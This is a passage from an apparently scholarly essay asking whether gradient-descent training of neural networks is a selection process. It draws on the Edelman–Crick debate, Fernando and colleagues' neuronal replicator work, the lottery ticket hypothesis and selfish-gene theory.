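Even if nothing reproduces, we can still claim that training built or kept a component because of what the component does. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, defends a related view of biological function. On a common theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Garson argues that this selection need not be natural selection over evolutionary time, as many people assume, because the brain structures people use for reading have a function although reading is too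 recent for them to have evolved for it. By similar reasoning, the function of a name mover is to move names and not to warm the computer chip, because only moving names affected the corrections to its weights.

### Edelman's neuronal groups and Crick's objection

Neuroscientists argued about the same question in the 1980s. Gerald Edelman's *Neural Darwinism* (1987) proposed that selection acts on neuronal groups, which are sets of hundreds to thousands of strongly connected neurons. In a later review with the same title, Edelman (1993) describes two stages of selection. During development, cells divide, move, connect and die in ways that genes do not fully specify, so every brain ends up with a large and varied stock of groups. Experience then strengthens some connections within and between groups and weakens others, so the groups that responded usefully to a signal become more likely to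 respond to similar signals later.

Edelman contrasted selection with instruction. He thought the world does not come divided into labelled objects, so the brain cannot take in information about it as a computer reads a tape. In his view, the brain must already contain varied groups of neurons, and signals from the world then favour some of them. He drew partly on the immune system, where cells that happen to bind an invader multiply.

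Francis Crick attacked Edelman's theory in "Neural Edelmanism" (1989). The Scientist's *University Briefs* reported that he also told an audience in San Diego that Edelman's book contained misleading claims about itself. According to Edelman's own list of Crick's objections, quoted in Fehlinger's *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)* (2000), Crick saw little evidence that neuronal groups exist, thought the theory did not need them, and could find no worthwhile comparison between natural selection and brain development.

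Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, also quote Crick as accepting that one could treat a stronger synapse, or connection between neurons, as the counterpart of more cells in the immune system, and so speak of the selection of synapses. But he added that "this would describe almost all theories of neural nets". If strengthening is enough for selection, then every network that learns by changing its weights undergoes selection, and the term doesn't distinguish one such network from another.

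Crick's other remark concerned a simulation in which a confused mass of connections turned into fairly distinct groups. He thought the change was too extreme to count as the selection of groups, since the groups had hardly existed beforehand, and suggested calling it "group formation" instead. The same objection applies to attention heads. The eight heads that Singh and colleagues studied started with random weights and became induction heads, so "head formation" describes most of what happened to them.

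The immune system also has the copying that Edelman's theory lacks. When a B-cell binds an invader, it divides into many cells that carry its genes. These genes mutate at a very high rate, and over time the antibodies bind more tightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this process has the character of selection, although its results are lost when the body dies. Selection with real copying can therefore take place within one lifetime. A neuronal group that responds well only becomes more responsive, without dividing into several groups.

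Edelman replied that natural selection works through differential reproduction, whereas selection by experience works through "differential amplification" of populations of synapses. He therefore never claimed that groups reproduce, and he blamed his critics' objections on misconceptions about selection. He also cited evidence that groups exist. When researchers showed a cat a moving bar, neighbouring neurons in its visual cortex fired together about 40 times a second, and they stopped doing so when the bar disappeared. This supports the existence of groups but provides little evidence about whether anything selects them.

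The evolutionary theorist Richard Michod sided with Edelman. In his analogy, the chance that a neuronal group will respond again takes the place of an organism's reproductive success. Crick replied that it was "very loose talk" even to call organisms units of selection. He argued that only genes deserve the name. Crick was using "unit of selection" to mean a replicator, while Michod meant something closer to an interactor. Hull had tried to clear up this confusion nine years before Crick's article.

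### Selection without evolution

Fernando and colleagues think Edelman, Crick and Michod were partly wrong because they did not distinguish two meanings of "selection". Price had distinguished them in a paper published after his death. In the older sense, to select is to pick out part of a set, as when someone turns a dial to find a radio station. Darwin's selection is different because offspring are new things, not a subset of their parents. Price wanted a theory that covered both.

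Price illustrated selection with beakers of liquid. Suppose two beakers each hold 100 ml of dye, one at a concentration of 30% and the other at 10%, and someone pours away half of the weaker dye. The average concentration rises from 20% to about 23%, and the selection term of Price's equation accounts for the whole rise. For a neuronal group, the pattern of connections corresponds to the concentration, and the chance of becoming active corresponds to the amount of liquid. Edelman's theory is therefore about selection in Price's sense, and so are many accounts of learning.

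Fernando and colleagues deny that selection among neuronal groups is Darwinian. They use Maynard Smith's definition, which requires a unit of evolution to multiply and its offspring to resemble it, though not always, so that there is variation. Fire multiplies but has no heredity, while mules have parents and vary but do not multiply. Neuronal groups don't multiply either, so no information passes from one group to a copy of itself.

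They also argue that the difference matters in practice, using the example of robots searching a mountain range for the highest point. If each robot climbs alone, many get stuck on minor peaks. The search improves if robots in better positions get more of the available time and energy, which is competition without copying. It improves again if a robot on high ground can call the others to join it. Its location then spreads to other robots, which Fernando and colleagues count as replication.

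To test this, they compared several methods for designing the controller of a real type of robot. The robot had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle under changing light. Every method had 8 million trials in total. A perfect controller scored 1, and a randomly generated one scored 0.02 on average.

| Method | Does it copy good controllers? | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
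| Evolution with copying between neighbours on a grid | Yes | 1.00 |
| Another evolutionary method | Yes | 0.82 |
| The grid method with copying removed | No | 0.38 |
| Five kinds of hill-climbing with random restarts | No | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The third row is the most informative because its method differs from the first row's only in lacking replication. The method still gives more trials to better controllers, just as better groups become more active in Edelman's theory. As a result, it does much better than the hill-climbers but comes nowhere near a solution.

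The result does not carry over directly to gradient descent. Fernando and colleagues chose a hard task with noisy scores, and they acknowledge that a simple hill-climber once beat an evolutionary method on a problem designed to suit evolution. More importantly, all of these methods change controllers blindly and then test whether the change helped, whereas gradient descent calculates the slope for every weight before each step. Heads in training resemble the robots that cannot call each other, since each of the eight heads had to learn induction for itself, but training uses the slope to update the heads, and the robots have no such information.

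Fernando and colleagues then asked how real copying between groups of neurons could work. Their neuronal replicator hypothesis, developed in papers from 2008 and 2010, holds that the brain contains units of evolution. In one proposed mechanism, parallel fibres connect each neuron in layer A to a partner in layer B. When A's neurons fire at random, the connections among them make some fire just after others, and their partners in B fire in a similar order. Because many synapses strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, B develops connections like A's. In simulation, the researchers could evolve networks of 20 to 30 neurons this way.

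This would be copying, because a different circuit in A would have produced a different circuit in B. Learning can therefore be a way of copying if the original supplies what the learner has to match. Training a language model does not meet this condition, because each head's corrections depend on the next token in the text, not on how closely it matches another head. It is unknown whether brains copy circuits this way, as Fernando and colleagues said in 2012 when they offered their mechanism as a toy model to encourage experiments.

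### Whether gradient descent selects anything

The simplest objection to calling gradient descent a selection process is that it has no population. Ordinary training changes a single network and doesn't produce alternative versions to select from.

The reply that gradient descent picks the best of all the small steps it could take relies on too broad a definition of selection, because the steps that training does not take never exist. By that definition, a marble rolling into a bowl would also be selecting its path from all the possible ones.

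Another reply appeals to evolution strategies, a family of training methods that do have a population. They make many slightly altered copies of a network, score them all, and move the weights towards the alterations that scored well. Take a network with a single weight *w*, which is now 1, and a loss of (*w* − 3)². Copies with weights of 1.1 and 0.9 have losses of 3.61 and 4.41. The estimated slope is

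(3.61 − 4.41) / (1.1 − 0.9) = −4

The exact slope is 2 × (1 − 3), which is also −4. With a step size of 0.01, both methods move the weight to 1.04, so the result doesn't show which one was used. But only the evolution strategy involves selection, because it makes and discards two variants, while gradient descent makes none. These variants are also whole networks, so comparing them would not make the heads within a network compete with each other.

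A better defence treats the subnetworks within a single network as the population. According to a popular version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, a randomly initialised network already contains a subnetwork that is fairly good at the task, and training strengthens it and weakens the rest. This would be selection among subnetworks, much like weathering among grains of quartz and feldspar. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this picture useful but rejects its strongest forms. A random network may well contain something that detects edges, because edge detectors are simple. It is very unlikely to contain a neuron that responds reliably to dogs, because there are far too many equally complex things it could respond to instead.

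The experiments behind the hypothesis do not require such a neuron. Researchers train a network, keep perhaps the largest 10% of its weights, reset those weights to their starting values, and train the small network that remains. It often does nearly as well as the full one. A commenter on the post points out that this shows only that the small network could learn the task by itself, not that training the full network found and used it. The commenter also cites later work that found the original claim wrong for large networks.

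Another commenter mentions stronger evidence that circuits are present from the start. Researchers kept a network's random weights fixed and only chose which ones to remove, and the network correctly classified 65% of the images in a standard ten-category dataset, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The post's author replies that choosing which weights to remove is itself a kind of training. If several connections join each pair of neurons, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one can get a weight of 11 by keeping 8, 2 and 1 and removing the others. Removing connections could produce any circuit, but it would be odd to say that the network already contained them all, except in the sense that a block of marble contains a statue. One reader thought this made the simple picture sound more wrong than it is, since every weight begins as part of many good and bad subcircuits and its gradient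 depends on the balance between them. The author agreed that this was plausible.

The post's own proposal is that the tickets are functions and not parts. If the weights start at *θ*₀ and change by a small amount Δ, the network's output is approximately

*f*(*x*, *θ*₀) + Δ × (slope of *f* with respect to the weights at *θ*₀)

In very large networks, the weights may change so little that this approximation holds throughout training. The starting weights then determine which functions the network can learn, and training finds one that fits the data.

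The approximation fails in the toy network. A part with two weights of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the output, and the formula predicts that raising both weights by 4.95 will bring the output to 1. It would actually bring the output to about 25.5, and the correct increase is 0.9. The approximation also implies, as a commenter notes, that individual neurons keep computing what they computed at the start, so it cannot explain how a head with random weights becomes an induction head.

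Training therefore resembles selection to the extent that the final result was present at the start. The neurons that He and colleagues trained on modular addition are the best case for selection, since each kept one of its initial frequencies. In the induction experiments, the starting weights influenced which head became the strongest, but the ability developed during training. Crick's distinction between selecting a group and forming one applies to both cases, and most attention heads are closer to formation.

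### Shared mathematics

Some theorists would say that this search for a population is beside the point, because learning and evolution have the same formal structure. *Design for an Individual* cites a series of papers to this effect, and the equivalence with Bayes' rule is easy to check. Suppose that a doctor thinks two diagnoses equally likely, and that a test result has a probability of 0.6 under one and 0.2 under the other. The first diagnosis now has a probability of

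0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

Suppose that half the bacteria in a dish are type A and leave six descendants each, while the other half are type B and leave two each. The share of As in the next generation is 0.5 × 6 / (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2), which is also 75%. A type's share of the population corresponds to probability, and its fitness corresponds to the likelihood of the evidence.

However, an equation that describes replicators can also describe things that don't replicate, such as diagnoses. Fernando and colleagues make this point about an equation for how molecules replicate, mutate and compete. With suitable constants, it also describes a standard rule for how synapses learn. They note that nothing replicates when a computer solves the equation, because the equation only models what replicators would do. Researchers can apply results from one field to the other because the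 equation is the same, but this doesn't show that both fields study populations of replicators.

Watson and colleagues mostly use the equivalence between learning and evolution to explain evolution rather than learning. They think it shows that evolution is more intelligent than anyone had realised, which they find more interesting than the conclusion others have drawn, that some kinds of learning are no cleverer than trial and error. They want to explain how single cells became animals, or how separate genes became chromosomes. In each case, parts that once reproduced by themselves came to reproduce only as members of a whole. Natural selection on wholes cannot explain this change, because the wholes did not exist yet. They hypothesise that selection on the parts changes the relationships between them in the way that learning changes the connections in a network, and that this can organise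 the parts into a whole without any selection on wholes.

This does not make attention heads units of selection. The theory's counterparts to a network's components are cells or genes that already reproduce, and it uses the mathematics of learning to describe how they interact. A head resembles a cell in an animal's body in that people copy it only along with the rest of its network. But the ancestors of an animal's cells lived and divided alone, whereas a head has no such past, so nothing had to suppress its independent reproduction.

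### Could a subnetwork be a selfish gene?

In Dawkins's theory, a selfish gene is all the copies of a piece of DNA in the world, rather than any single copy. It is selfish in the sense that it can spread because of its effects on its own copying, even if the organism suffers. A gene usually does best by helping its organism to breed, so the clearest examples are exceptions such as meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm. A parent with ten offspring would normally pass a given allele to five of them on average. If a driving allele reduces the number of offspring to eight but gets into 90% of them, it leaves an average of 7.2 copies, so it can spread while harming its carriers. Crick and Leslie Orgel argued in 1980 that some DNA is a parasite that multiplies within the genome.

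A selfish gene therefore needs a way of spreading that partly bypasses the success of the whole. Gradient descent seems to offer a subnetwork no such route. If *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on are the slopes of the loss for each weight, then a small step changes the loss by approximately

−*η* × (*g*₁² + *g*₂² + …)

When steps are small, each weight's own correction lowers the loss on the current batch in proportion to the square of its gradient, or leaves the loss unchanged if the gradient is zero. A subnetwork therefore cannot gain strength by raising that loss, in the way that a driving allele gains copies by reducing the number of offspring. Many training rules also add in earlier corrections, so a weight may briefly move in a direction that raises the loss. A subnetwork that does something the network's developers dislike may still grow if it lowers the training loss, but it would then be a useful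 part of a network with the wrong objective, not a parasite on it.

A subnetwork can persist without being copied or spreading, either because it leaves little error for a better one to learn from or because nothing deletes it, as unused DNA may remain in a genome.

| Claim about a subnetwork | What it requires | What redundancy would add |
|---|---|---|
| Training keeps it because of what it does | Corrections that depend on its effect on the loss | A reason for doubt, since the network could do without it |
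| It held back another subnetwork | A shared error | Evidence that the two could do the same job |
| It spread within the network | Copying | Nothing, unless the parts also share arbitrary details |
| It spread at the network's expense | Copying that does not depend on the network's success | Nothing by itself, though a real case would produce redundant copies |

Redundancy counts against the first claim, as the formula Gong and colleagues used for hidden backups shows. The slope of *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b* with respect to the backup's *b* is 1 − *q*, which is zero while the name movers work. A perfect backup would get no correction for this task, so training could not be maintaining it as a backup. If dropout switched the name movers off 10% of the time, the average slope would be 0.1, giving the backup a weak but steady signal. Real backups contribute a little even in the intact network, and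 many serve other functions, so they are not as isolated from correction as the formula suggests.

Redundancy can also help selection by supplying variety before anything is chosen. If each head had a 5% chance of starting with weights well suited to a task, at least one of eight heads would have such weights 34% of the time, and at least one of 144 nearly always would. The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed something similar for the brain, which grows more connections than it needs and then keeps the useful ones. Fernando and colleagues count this as selection but not evolution, because it happens once and the survivors leave no offspring. They add that whether it counts as evolution would be a more open question if the brain went through many rounds of growth and pruning.

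Redundancy can also help a reproducing population improve. Two RNA molecules with different sequences may do the same job equally well, while only one is a single mutation away from doing it better. A population spread over many such sequences is more likely to include one that is close to an improvement, and that sequence's descendants can then take over. Backup heads also do similar work in different ways, and training may improve one more easily than another. But the improved head has no descendants, so the other heads can improve only through their own weight updates.

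The conditions for a selfish gene could exist in networks whose components a program copies. In the experiment that replaced inefficient neurons with copies of efficient ones, whether a neuron left copies depended on its efficiency score and not directly on the loss. The program would therefore keep copying a neuron that scored well but made the network slightly worse, and its descendants would fill the layer until gradient descent corrected them or the engineers changed the score.
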